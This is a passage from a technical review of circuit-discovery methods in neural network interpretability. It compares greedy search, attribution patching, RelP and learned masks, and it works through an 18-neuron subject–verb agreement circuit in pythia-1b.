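| KL divergence, corrupted prompts | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
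| Task's own score, corrupted prompts | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| KL divergence, zeros | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The search that produced the 68-connection result used the task's own score. With that score, the method did worse than chance on Greater-Than over the full range of thresholds, so a good circuit at one threshold is little evidence of how well the method will do at others. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-built circuits are also imperfect references, because the researchers who found them may have missed some connections and included unnecessary ones.

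The later *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) also searches backward, but for whole paths from the input to the output. It starts at the logits, extends each partial path one node at a time, and drops any whose effect falls below a threshold. This assumes that completing a path can't increase its effect. On IOI, the method found 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-built circuit but only 47.6% of its connections. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, it scored nearly as well as patching one connection at a time for IOI in GPT-2 small (a CPR of 2.24 against 2.30), but much worse in the larger Qwen-2.5 (0.35 against 1.21). Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few paths in the larger model.

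Another approach is to shrink the network before searching it. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first scores attention heads with a quick measure, which combines the size of a head's weights with how much its activations differ between the original and corrupted prompts, and discards those with low scores. It also keeps the best heads from a second ranking that ignores this difference, because some circuits need heads that behave the same way on both prompts. This removed 56% of the heads on average before the slower patching search began. The quick measure couldn't replace that search, because on its own it found larger circuits for the same performance.

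### How the result depends on the path taken

Two invented examples with three neurons show how each procedure can fail. In the first, neuron a is moderately useful alone, while b and c are useless unless both are included, in which case they work perfectly. A circuit passes if it scores at least 0.9.

| Circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| empty, b, or c | 0 |
| a | 0.5 |
| a and b, or a and c | 0.5 |
| b and c | 1 |
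| a, b and c | 1 |

Forward selection adds neuron a first, since it has the best score alone. Adding either b or c then leaves the score at 0.5. A search that stops when nothing improves would end here with a failing circuit. A search that continues until the circuit passes adds both b and c, in arbitrary order, and ends with all three neurons. Backward elimination then removes a, because b and c still score 1 without it, but keeps b and c, because deleting either would lower the score to 0.5. The order of deletion makes no difference here, and the final circuit is the smallest one that passes.

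This example also breaks the condition behind the 63% guarantee, because c adds nothing to an empty circuit but a full point to a circuit that contains b.

In the second example, *a* alone is enough to pass the test, and the only circuit without *a* that passes is *b* and *c* together. Forward selection finds *a* immediately, but the result of backward elimination depends on the order in which it tests the components.

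- If the search deletes a first, b and c still pass. Neither can go after that, so the circuit has two neurons.
- If it deletes b first, a and c still pass. The search can't delete a, because c alone fails, but it can delete c. The circuit has one neuron.

Both final circuits pass, and neither can lose another neuron. Nothing in the two-neuron result would tell a researcher that a smaller circuit exists.

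Conmy and colleagues built a similar case in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, either of which could trigger the output. ACDC deleted the first head it tried and kept the second, so which head survives depends only on the order of testing. This is the right result for a researcher who wants the smallest sufficient circuit, but a complete circuit would include both heads.

### Adding first and pruning afterwards

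Forward selection followed by pruning finds the smallest circuit in both examples, but it doesn't always do so, because pruning can only remove components that forward selection added. Suppose the first example also contained neurons d and e, each of which raises the score by 0.25 when added to a circuit that contains a. Forward selection would choose a, then d, then e, and stop at a score of 1. Pruning couldn't remove any of the three, and the search would never have tried b and c together.

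*LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) uses a combined search of this kind on a small transformer that predicts radar signals from the positions of markers on a moving person. According to the Doppler law, the radar's frequency shift is proportional to the person's speed towards or away from it, so doubling that speed should double the predicted shift. The score measures how closely the model follows this rule over a range of speeds. A perfect match scores 1, and the full model scores 0.988. To test a circuit, Chen and colleagues run the model on the original movement and patch in the circuit's activations from the same movement at a different speed.

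The search raises its target in steps.

1. Set the target at 30% of the full model's score. Add whichever component improves the score most, and repeat until the circuit reaches the target.
2. Put the components added in this round in a random order. Delete the first one that the circuit can lose while still meeting the target, and repeat until no more can go.
3. Carry out step 2 from the same starting circuit in eight random orders. Keep the smallest result, or the one with the best score if there is a tie.
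4. Raise the target by ten percentage points and continue from that circuit, up to 90%.

The model has 18 components, each an attention head or an MLP block. Some are in a spatial part, which compares markers, and the others are in a temporal part, which compares moments in time.

| Target | Circuit size | Components added |
|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | 3 | Temporal MLP block, temporal heads 6 and 7 |
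| 60% | 4 | Temporal head 1 |
| 70% | 5 | Spatial MLP block |
| 80% | 6 | Temporal head 4 |
| 90% | 9 | Temporal heads 0 and 2, spatial head 4 |

The final nine components recovered 91% of the full model's score. Ranking the components by how well each did alone would have given a different circuit. Temporal head 5 did better alone than heads 0, 2 or 4, but the search included those three and left head 5 out. Forward selection chooses components by how much they add to the current circuit, and head 5 apparently added less.

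Trying several orders takes little compute and protects against the problem in the second example. A third of all orders in that example begin with a and lead to the larger circuit, so the chance that eight random orders all lead to it is about 1 in 6,600. The protection is much weaker if good orders are rare. If only one order in a hundred led to the smallest circuit, eight attempts would have about an 8% chance of finding it.

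Chen and colleagues' search also never reconsiders components added in earlier rounds. If the three additions in the last round made temporal head 1 redundant, it would still stay in the circuit. Each circuit is therefore contained in the next, which makes the sequence easy to read, but the nine-component circuit may be larger than necessary. The search uses only sufficiency. Chen and colleagues checked necessity afterwards by patching everything except the nine components, and the model hardly responded to the change in speed.

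### Nearly tied choices

In the invented examples, deletions clearly pass or fail, but in a real network many candidates have almost the same effect, and small numerical differences can decide between them. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how often this happens in flyvis, a model of motion vision in the fruit fly. The model's wiring follows a map of the fly's brain and has 604 classes of connection, each covering all the contacts from one cell type to another. The search used ten of the 50 trained versions of flyvis.

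The fly has eight types of cell that respond to motion in particular directions. A circuit passed if at least six of them kept roughly the same direction preference as in the full model. Starting from a fixed core, forward selection of whole cell types succeeded in six of the ten versions, after four to nine additions. Forward selection of single connections failed in all ten, even after 60 additions. The score was a whole number from 0 to 8, so most single additions didn't change it, and the search was often in the same position as in the first invented example after it chose a.

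Dhawan then started with all the connections in each of the six successful sets of cell types and deleted connections one at a time. This reduced the number of connections outside the core from between 71 and 164 to between 13 and 31. So these six versions contained circuits well within the limit of 60 additions that forward selection hadn't found. Starting from a large circuit that works can be better than building up from a small one when the score doesn't reward partial progress.

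At 455 of the 615 pruning steps (74%), the candidates were too close to rank reliably, because repeated runs on a GPU can give slightly different numbers. Another run could therefore have kept different connections, which undermines any claim that these particular ones are the ones that matter. The ambiguity doesn't affect the finding that small circuits exist, since all six final circuits passed the test in three repeated evaluations.

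Dhawan's other searches show that a greedy search will also find circuits that pass only because the test is flawed. One search replaced the signal on each missing connection with its average over the same video clip used in the test. It reached the target in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connections. But just three of the 16 circuits contained any route from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages carried information about the clip into the network, so the circuits didn't need to process the input.

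### Components that work against the behaviour

In GPT-2 small, some attention heads, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the correct name on the IOI task. A search that rewards a high logit difference will delete these heads whenever it can, because the score improves without them. Vig and colleagues' ten heads could match the effect of all 144 partly because many of the other heads reduced that effect.

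These deletions can also lead the search to remove helpful components. Suppose p contributes 0.9 to the score, q contributes 0.4 and d contributes −0.3, for a total of 1. If the test requires a score of at least 0.9, backward elimination can delete d, which raises the score to 1.3, and then q, which lowers it to 0.9, leaving only p. The search can delete q, which helps, only because deleting d first raised the score.

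An upper limit prevents this but causes another problem. If the score has to stay between 0.9 and 1.1, deleting any one of the three components moves it out of this range, so the search keeps them all. Yet p alone scores 0.9, which is within the range. The search misses this smaller circuit because it would have to delete q and d together, and it tests only one component at a time.

Both problems occur in practice. When Conmy and colleagues searched for an IOI circuit with a high logit difference, some circuits exceeded 15, while the full model's logit difference is about 4. They also tried a rule that deletes a connection if this doesn't move the circuit's logit difference much further from the full model's. During a single run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When it is above the full model's, the search deletes a helpful connection because this brings the circuit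 closer to the model, but it would keep the same connection when the circuit is below, so the result depends even more on the order in which connections are tested.

In flyvis, Dhawan tried a test that required a circuit to keep at least 80% of the response to one stimulus, with no upper limit. Greedy search found sets of two to eight connections that passed. A stricter test compared the direction and size of the response on eight clips, and the same sets reproduced the full model's response on at most two of them.

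Conmy and colleagues found KL divergence the least flawed score, because it also rises when a circuit is more confident in the right answer than the full model is. But ACDC recovered the negative name movers, heads that make the right answer less likely, only at a very low threshold, τ = 0.00398. The resulting circuit had 443 connections and included several heads that are not in the hand-built circuit. Andersen and colleagues likewise warn that automatic searches may omit components that hurt performance.

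Whether to keep such components depends on what the researcher claims about the circuit. A researcher who wants to know which parts produce the right answer can leave them out and say so. A researcher who claims that the circuit behaves like the model has to keep them, because without them the circuit will be more confident than the model and won't reproduce some of its mistakes. In that case, the search needs a low threshold and a score that penalizes overshoot, and the circuit will usually be larger.

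## Ranking neurons by gradient and learning masks

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, for a total of about 459,000 at every token position. Patching them one at a time on 300 sentence pairs would take about 138 million runs for a single position, and forward selection would repeat almost all of them after each addition. Searches at this scale use gradients instead, either to estimate what patching each neuron would do or to adjust a keep-or-drop value for every neuron at once.

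### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Let m be the output score, such as the logit difference. A neuron has activation v on the original prompt and v′ on the other prompt, so patching it changes the score by m(v′) − m(v). With the prompt fixed, m depends only on this one activation, and a straight line approximates it near v:

m(v′) ≈ m(v) + (v′ − v) · ∂m/∂v

Subtracting m(v) from both sides gives the attribution score, a first-order estimate of the effect of patching:

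m(v′) − m(v) ≈ (v′ − v) · ∂m/∂v

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "key" and 0.5 for "keys", and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6, so patching the neuron should lower the preference for "is" by about 0.6. For a head or a block, whose output is a vector, the estimate is the sum of this product over every number in the vector.

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradients for all components in a single backward pass. So one run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to score every neuron in the model, a method called attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues apply it to connections by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Arora and colleagues subtract the activations in the opposite order, so neurons that help the right answer get positive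 scores. The examples below use the same order.

The estimate fails when the output score is far from linear in the neuron's activation. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the other, patching lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the neuron's attribution score is zero.

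*AtP* (2024) found this problem in attention heads, where an attention weight close to its limit barely responds to small changes. It also found components whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel, which can make an important component's score misleadingly small. To address these problems, it recomputed the attention weights exactly, using gradients only for the later steps, and dropped random parts of the backward pass so that the effects don't always cancel.

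*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead scores all heads with attribution patching, then uses a second-order term to correct only the estimates it flags as unreliable. This term accounts for how the gradient changes near the original activation. The correction wouldn't help in the flat example, because the gradient isn't changing at 2 either.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

Integrated gradients addresses the flat example by averaging the gradient over n points between the two activations:

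score = (v − v′) · (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂v, evaluated at v′ + (i/n)(v − v′) for i = 1 to n

With five points between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 at 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The average gradient is 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

Arora and colleagues vary the neuron's own activation in this way, using ten backward passes. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the token vectors of the two prompts, so all the activations change together, using five steps. Their version also works with KL divergence. Plain attribution patching doesn't, because it takes the gradient at the intact model, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is therefore zero for every component.

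Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject–verb agreement, plain attribution produced completely unfaithful circuits until they had 1,000 connections, partly because it gave a low score to the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP block. Integrated gradients ranked that connection highly. But on IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

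Integrated gradients found better circuits than plain attribution, even though its errors were about as large and its full ranking of connections agreed less well with real patching. Its ranking agreed better only among roughly the top 50 connections, but for a search, those matter far more than the order of the thousands it will discard.

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants when computing gradients.

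| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization, which rescales a vector | The divisor is constant |
| Activation function x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | The factor σ(x) is constant |
| Attention | The weights given to each position are constant |
| Product of two signals inside an MLP block | The gradient is halved |

The activation function x · σ(x) is one place where RelP can help. Its minimum is −0.28, at x = −1.28, so the ordinary gradient there is zero, which implies that changing x would have no effect. But setting x to 0 would raise the output by 0.28. RelP uses σ(−1.28), or 0.22, as the gradient, and multiplying it by the change of 1.28 gives the correct 0.28. This estimate is exact only when x is changed to zero.

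The halving prevents double counting. If signals with values 3 and 4 are multiplied, the gradient for each is the value of the other. Multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24, twice the actual product. Arora and colleagues prove that halving these gradients preserves the total score as it passes back through the layers.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared plain attribution and RelP scores with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. RelP's gains over plain attribution were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The most extreme result was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for plain attribution and 0.956 for RelP.

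RelP has less of an advantage when the search is for connections between whole heads and blocks. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and found that RelP and plain attribution had the same average CMD (the distance between circuit and model over a range of circuit sizes), 0.08. Because RelP freezes the attention weights, its score for a neuron also omits any effect the neuron has by changing where a head attends.

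### Taking the k highest scores

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is top-k selection, which Vig and colleagues used for neurons. It is greedy, since each step takes the best remaining component, but it doesn't update the scores as the circuit grows. If the components' effects added up, top-k selection would give the best circuit of every size.

It can fail when components interact, even if the scores are accurate. Suppose neurons a, b and c are each 1 on the original prompt and 0 when patched, and the output score is

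min(1, a + b) + 0.3c

Neurons a and b are substitutes, so either one is enough for the first term. The full model scores 1.3.

| Neuron | Effect of patching it alone | Integrated gradients with all three changing together |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If patching alone determines the ranking, c ranks first, and a circuit of one neuron scores 0.3 when a or b would have scored 1. Integrated gradients divides the credit between a and b, so both rank above c. The top neuron is then a good choice, but the top two together still score only 1. Forward selection would add one of them and then c, because the other would no longer contribute anything, and the circuit would score 1.3.

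When two neurons work only together, scoring them independently gives each full credit for their joint effect. ACDC retests each connection after earlier deletions, and Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that scoring every connection independently may be less accurate than this kind of search.

### Choosing connections that form a graph

When the components are connections, the highest-scoring ones may not join up. A connection into a head is useless if the circuit contains no route from that head to the output. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by building the circuit backwards from the logits:

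1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. List the connections outside the circuit that lead into a component already in it.
3. Add the one with the largest score, ignoring its sign, together with the component it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n connections.
5. Delete any component with no incoming or no outgoing connections, and repeat until none are left. (The token vectors need no incoming connection, and the logits need no outgoing one.)

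Ignoring the sign keeps connections that work against the right answer. The procedure produced more faithful circuits than taking the top n connections. It guarantees that every component has a route to the output, but not that the input can reach every component. With plain attribution scores for subject–verb agreement, step 5 deleted the entire circuit at 100 and 200 connections.

The search also doesn't look ahead. If a connection with a score of 0.9 leads into a head whose only connection to the output scores 0.1, the search can't add the 0.9 connection until it has added the 0.1 connection. It may use up all n connections on mediocre alternatives first.

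Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced this step with integer linear programming, which can consider all the connections together. Each connection e has an attribution score a(e) and a variable x(e), which is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 otherwise. The program finds the values that

maximize Σ a(e) · x(e), subject to Σ x(e) ≤ k

Other constraints require every component in use to have at least one incoming and one outgoing connection, except at the two ends of the network. The table compares this program with the greedy procedure on the benchmark's validation data, using the same kind of attribution scores for both. Lower is better for CMD, and higher is better for CPR, which increases with performance on the task.

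| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, integer program | CPR, greedy | CPR, integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.041 | 0.037 | 2.93 | 2.92 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.024 | 2.26 | 2.19 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.065 | 5.44 | 5.35 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.135 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.125 | 1.822 | 1.824 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.048 | 1.922 | 1.920 |

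The integer program improved CMD in three of the six cases and CPR in only two. Nikankin and colleagues also tried a simpler change, discarding connections whose scores weren't consistently positive or negative across ten resampled versions of the training data. With the greedy procedure, this raised CPR in all six cases but often made CMD much worse. On the test data, they combined the integer program with this filter for CPR, and with a minimum share of positive connections for CMD. Each combination beat the greedy baseline in four of six cases.

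In early experiments, the integer program achieved much higher total scores than the greedy procedure, but its circuits weren't much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the attribution scores don't match the connections' true importance closely enough. Adding up the scores may also contribute, because a sum ignores interactions between connections even if each score is accurate.

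### About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used top-k selection to find neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four types of sentence, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with the more distant noun. For each type, they computed attribution scores on 300 pairs, each with one singular and one plural subject, and took the k highest-scoring components as the circuit. To test it, they used 40 other pairs and replaced the activation of each component outside the circuit with its average. They also ablated the circuit itself. If the circuit includes everything important, this should lower the model's preference for the correct verb form to its level under full ablation.

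Arora and colleagues first compared two ways of dividing up an MLP block. The block computes 14,336 neuron activations, then mixes them into 4,096 output numbers that it adds to the residual stream. With integrated gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output numbers. They suggest this is because the block applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which encourages individual activations to have distinct roles. Nothing comparable encourages the individual output numbers to have distinct roles.

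The activations also had more extreme attribution scores than the outputs, so fewer of them were needed for the same total effect. The top-scoring activations were spread through the layers, while the top-scoring outputs were mostly in the last two. The gap in circuit size was again about a hundredfold in Gemma 2 2B, and activations also gave much smaller circuits in Gemma 2 9B.

They then compared neurons with the usual alternative, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. RelP closed this gap, and neuron circuits reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons.

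This is good evidence that a small neuron circuit doesn't require an SAE, at least for this task. Neurons are also more practical, since an SAE takes extra training and reproduces the model's activations imperfectly. But 200 neurons is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, because top-k selection never checks whether the circuit still works without one of its neurons.

A circuit with few neurons can have many connections. Arora and colleagues used RelP to score the connections among the top 1,000 neurons. Their best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

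They also looked for circuits without a second prompt by measuring each neuron's contribution relative to an activation of zero. For agreement, neuron activations again gave much smaller circuits than the other parts of the model they tried. They used the same approach on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 of these by hand, using automatically written descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital.

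Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. With the Texas group suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state. However, the researchers had also removed 12 neurons from the circuit by hand because these were active on every task. Removing them makes the circuit easier to read, but the model may still need them to answer.

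### Learning which components to keep

Instead of scoring components and then selecting them, a search can learn the selection by gradient descent. It gives each component a mask value z between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the component and 0 replaces its activation with the one from the other prompt:

activation used = z · original activation + (1 − z) · other activation

The model's weights stay fixed, and training changes only the masks. The loss has two parts:

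loss = KL divergence from the full model + size penalty

The divergence rises if the masks remove something the model needs, while the penalty pushes the masks towards 0. After training, masks above a threshold become 1 and the rest become 0. All the masks change together, so the gradient for one component depends on how much of the others is currently present. If a and b are substitutes, b's mask can fall once a's is high enough. A fixed ranking can't account for this.

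Rounding can still break a circuit. Suppose any one of three neurons is enough, and each has a mask of 1/3. Their contributions add up to a full signal, so the divergence is low, but rounding at 0.5 deletes all three. Some methods reduce this risk by adding random noise to the masks during training so that they are often exactly 0 or 1.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used masks on connections. They also gave each component a mask that could switch off all its outgoing connections at once, because training had trouble reaching very small circuits without it. They compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and plain attribution patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. All the circuits kept about 3.4% of the connections, and each search ran on one GPU.

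| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing randomly between the two names gives a divergence of 0.69, so only the Edge Pruning circuits did better than chance. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changed because it took the same number of training steps in both cases. It also matched ACDC's faithfulness and performance on IOI with 2.65 times fewer connections. On two easier tasks, a single-template version of IOI and a task about gendered pronouns, the methods' results were much closer unless the circuits were very small.

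Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million connections, on logic problems such as "(not False) and True". They found a circuit of 1,041 connections for prompts with instructions and one of 1,464 for prompts with worked examples. The first circuit's accuracy was 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model, and the second's was 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. Despite the similar accuracy, the circuits gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% and 91% of prompts, respectively. The searches used 32 H100 GPUs. Bhaskar and colleagues say that even these circuits are hard to interpret in full.

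Masking connections becomes impractical at the level of neurons, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) therefore masked the components themselves in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*. In GPT-2 small, they trained 55,465 masks together, covering whole blocks, attention heads, MLP neurons and the individual numbers in each block's output. If a block's mask ends up at 0, everything inside the block is removed too.

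| Task | Attention heads kept (of 144) | MLP neurons kept (of 36,864) | KL from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 24,564 | 0.61 |
| Gendered pronouns | 37 | 1,333 | 0.49 |
| Greater-Than | 28 | 4,570 | 0.006 |

The IOI neuron count is the sum of the paper's figures for each layer; the 12,300 in its summary table is the number of neurons removed. The circuit kept two-thirds of the MLP neurons, so it is small only in its number of attention heads. Its average logit difference was 3.20, almost the same as the full model's 3.18, but the divergence was 0.61, so its predictions still differed considerably from the full model's.

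Edge Pruning had a lower divergence on IOI (0.36), but its circuit used 41 heads. Haider and colleagues' method needed 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning and 73 GB for attribution patching on connections. However, their method doesn't show which of the remaining components pass information to each other.

The sizes also depend on the penalties, which Haider and colleagues set separately for each kind of component, from 0.1 for MLP blocks to 5.0 for the neurons inside them. Different penalties could have led to cutting more heads and fewer neurons, or the reverse. These counts and the 200 neurons in Llama can't be used to determine which method finds smaller circuits, because the models, tests and units of counting differ.

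### Greedy removal and weight size in modular addition

In small networks, researchers can rescore every neuron after each removal and compare the result with a fixed ranking. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues did this in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) with networks that add two numbers modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. These networks have only 961 possible inputs.

They removed neurons from the first hidden layer in two ways. Greedy removal, the slower variant of backward elimination, deleted at each step the neuron whose absence raised the training error least. The other method ranked neurons once by the size of their outgoing weights and deleted the smallest first. The table shows how many neurons were left just before test accuracy first fell below 95%, averaged over five networks of each type.

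| Training method | Neurons in layer | Left by greedy removal | Left by weight-size removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 256 | 70 | 88 |
| Equalized | 256 | 155 | 215 |
| Standard | 2,048 | 73 | 143 |
| Equalized | 2,048 | 171 | 1,692 |
| Shrinking multipliers | 2,048 | 18 | 18 |

The training methods explain much of the pattern. Standard training here includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights, so neurons that receive only small gradients end up with almost no outgoing weight. Equalized training rescales the gradients to be the same size for every neuron's incoming weights, which keeps all the neurons in use. In the last type of network, each neuron has an adjustable multiplier that also shrinks during training, and only a few neurons keep large outgoing weights.

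Ranking neurons by weight size works well when most of them have faded, and in the last row both methods kept 18. In the wide equalized networks, the outgoing weights are almost the same size, so this ranking is nearly arbitrary. Deleting neurons in that order removes useful ones early, and accuracy falls below 95% with 1,692 still in place. Greedy removal measures how each deletion changes the output, given the earlier deletions, so it can find a working set a tenth as large. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from rescoring, because weight size also ignores the neurons' activations, which attribution scores include.

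A network with evenly sized weights doesn't necessarily need more neurons. When Sager and colleagues trained 256-neuron networks with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradients, the outgoing weights were nearly equal. Greedy removal still left only 77 neurons, close to the 70 it left after standard training, while removal by weight size left 142.

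## A worked search: eighteen neurons for subject–verb agreement

Yao and colleagues found the agreement circuit in pythia-1b by using a gradient ranking to choose candidates and greedy removal to trim them. They also made several choices by hand, and they describe most of these in enough detail for a reader to follow the whole search.

### The sentences

The dataset uses nouns for people, as in "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors"; "The key to the cabinet" only illustrates the task. Yao and colleagues combined 16 subject nouns with 16 distractor nouns and six prepositions, and tested the verb pairs is/are, was/were and has/have. They searched on 400 sentence pairs and evaluated the finished circuit on 192 other pairs built from the same nouns.

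The search divides each sentence into five positions: the first "the", the subject, the end of the preposition, the second "the" and the distractor. The model predicts the verb from the vector at the distractor, making this the prediction position. Yao and colleagues ignored both "the" positions because neurons there had very low attribution scores and none of the main heads took number information from them.

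### From all the neurons to 21 candidates

Yao and colleagues first looked for the attention head that carries grammatical number to the prediction position. They measured every head's necessity and sufficiency at that position and ranked the heads by the lower of the two scores. Head 7 in layer 13 scored 67%, head 2 in layer 15 scored 14%, and no other head exceeded 7%.

They then scored every MLP neuron with RelP, the gradient method that Arora and colleagues had used on Llama. This took about 40 seconds per token position on one GPU. They used the version that compares a neuron's activation with zero instead of with its value in the other sentence, but both versions ranked the same 50 neurons at the top.

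A few more candidates came from an earlier analysis with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction in a layer's vectors that carries a feature. In each layer, a single direction carried grammatical number, but this direction appeared to change between layers as MLP neurons added more information about number. Yao and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that write along the next layer's number direction. For each neuron, they multiplied its output vector by the difference between its singular and plural activations, then measured how closely the result pointed in that direction. They picked some of these neurons by hand, which brought the total to 21.

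The handpicking may not have mattered much. All 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 by two versions of RelP and by integrated gradients. But taking the top 35 would have nearly doubled the circuit.

### Three rounds of pruning

The pruning rule was a form of backward elimination:

1. Remove each neuron in turn from the current circuit, and measure the necessity and sufficiency of what remains on the training pairs.
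2. Permanently remove the neuron whose absence had the least effect on the two scores.
3. Repeat until three neurons are gone.

The search tested 60 reduced circuits (21, then 20, then 19) out of about two million possible subsets of the candidates. Each measurement took a second or two on the evaluation pairs, so the pruning would have needed only minutes of computation.

The rule removes the neuron with the smallest effect on agreement, whether that effect helps or hurts. Yao and colleagues wanted to keep neurons that strongly reduce the preference for the right verb, because they are part of how the model works. Five of the final 18 do this, and ablating all five strengthens that preference by about 25%.

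Yao and colleagues call the effect of the three removals negligible, but they give no numerical limit and don't explain how they weighed a change in necessity against one in sufficiency. They also don't report how a fourth removal would have affected either measure. The figure of eighteen therefore depends on where they chose to stop, and a slightly different tolerance could have led to 17 or 20.

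### What the neurons do

| Components | Position | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons | Subject | 1, 5, 8, 9 (two), 10 (two), 11 (two), 12 | Respond to plural nouns |
| 1 attention head | Prediction | 13 | Brings in the subject's number |
| 3 neurons | Prediction | 14 | Promote the matching verb |
| 5 neurons | Prediction | 14 (one), 15 (four) | Oppose the matching verb |

To check the first group, Yao and colleagues measured its activations on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 words that aren't nouns. The neuron in layer 5 averaged 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on the other words. The other nine show the same pattern, so at the subject these neurons represent singular as the absence of plural.

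At the prediction position, separate neurons respond to singular and plural subjects. One neuron in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and is almost inactive after singular ones. It promotes "are", "were" and "have" and suppresses "is", "was" and "has". Another neuron in the same layer does the opposite.

The head between the two groups outputs 256 numbers, but one direction in this output, found with DAS, carries essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. Patching that direction alone moved the score 71% of the way to its value for the other sentence, while patching the rest of the head's output moved the score slightly away from that value.

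Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2B, where an attention head also writes the subject's number in a single direction and a later neuron reads it. That neuron promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. A single Pythia neuron can't promote both in this way, because its activation function hardly goes below zero.

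### How close the circuit comes to its ceiling

Yao and colleagues compared the circuit with the whole area they had searched. This area consists of every neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, the head in layer 13, and every neuron in layers 14 and 15 at the prediction position. It contains 114,688 neurons, about 6,000 times as many as the circuit. (The ratio applies only to this area, not to the full model.)

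| Components | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 67% | 68% |
| Circuit: head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| Whole search area | 83% | 88% |

The circuit comes within five percentage points of the ceiling on both measures. In another test, Yao and colleagues left the circuit unchanged and replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the area with values from random sentences. The average preference for the right verb stayed between 3.5 and 3.7, compared with 3.48 normally, even when the random sentences had subjects of the opposite number.

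The first row of the table shows that the head accounts for most of the circuit's score. The ten subject neurons may still matter, because patching the circuit overwrites the head's output, including any signal those neurons would have sent through it. In this test they can affect the verb only by other routes, so the 83% is weak evidence that these particular ten neurons supply the head with grammatical number. Tests that patch subject neurons without the head are more informative, and Yao and colleagues ran such tests on larger sets of neurons when they studied training.

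The ceiling is below 100% because the area omits some known routes. Head 2 in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition also carry number information. The head in layer 13 takes about half as much number information from the preposition as directly from the subject. Yao and colleagues also excluded the MLP block at the subject in layer 0, the model's first layer. Ablating it made the model much worse at predicting the verb, whereas ablating the block in layer 5 had almost no effect. They suggest that layer 0 may build the number signal that the circuit then carries.

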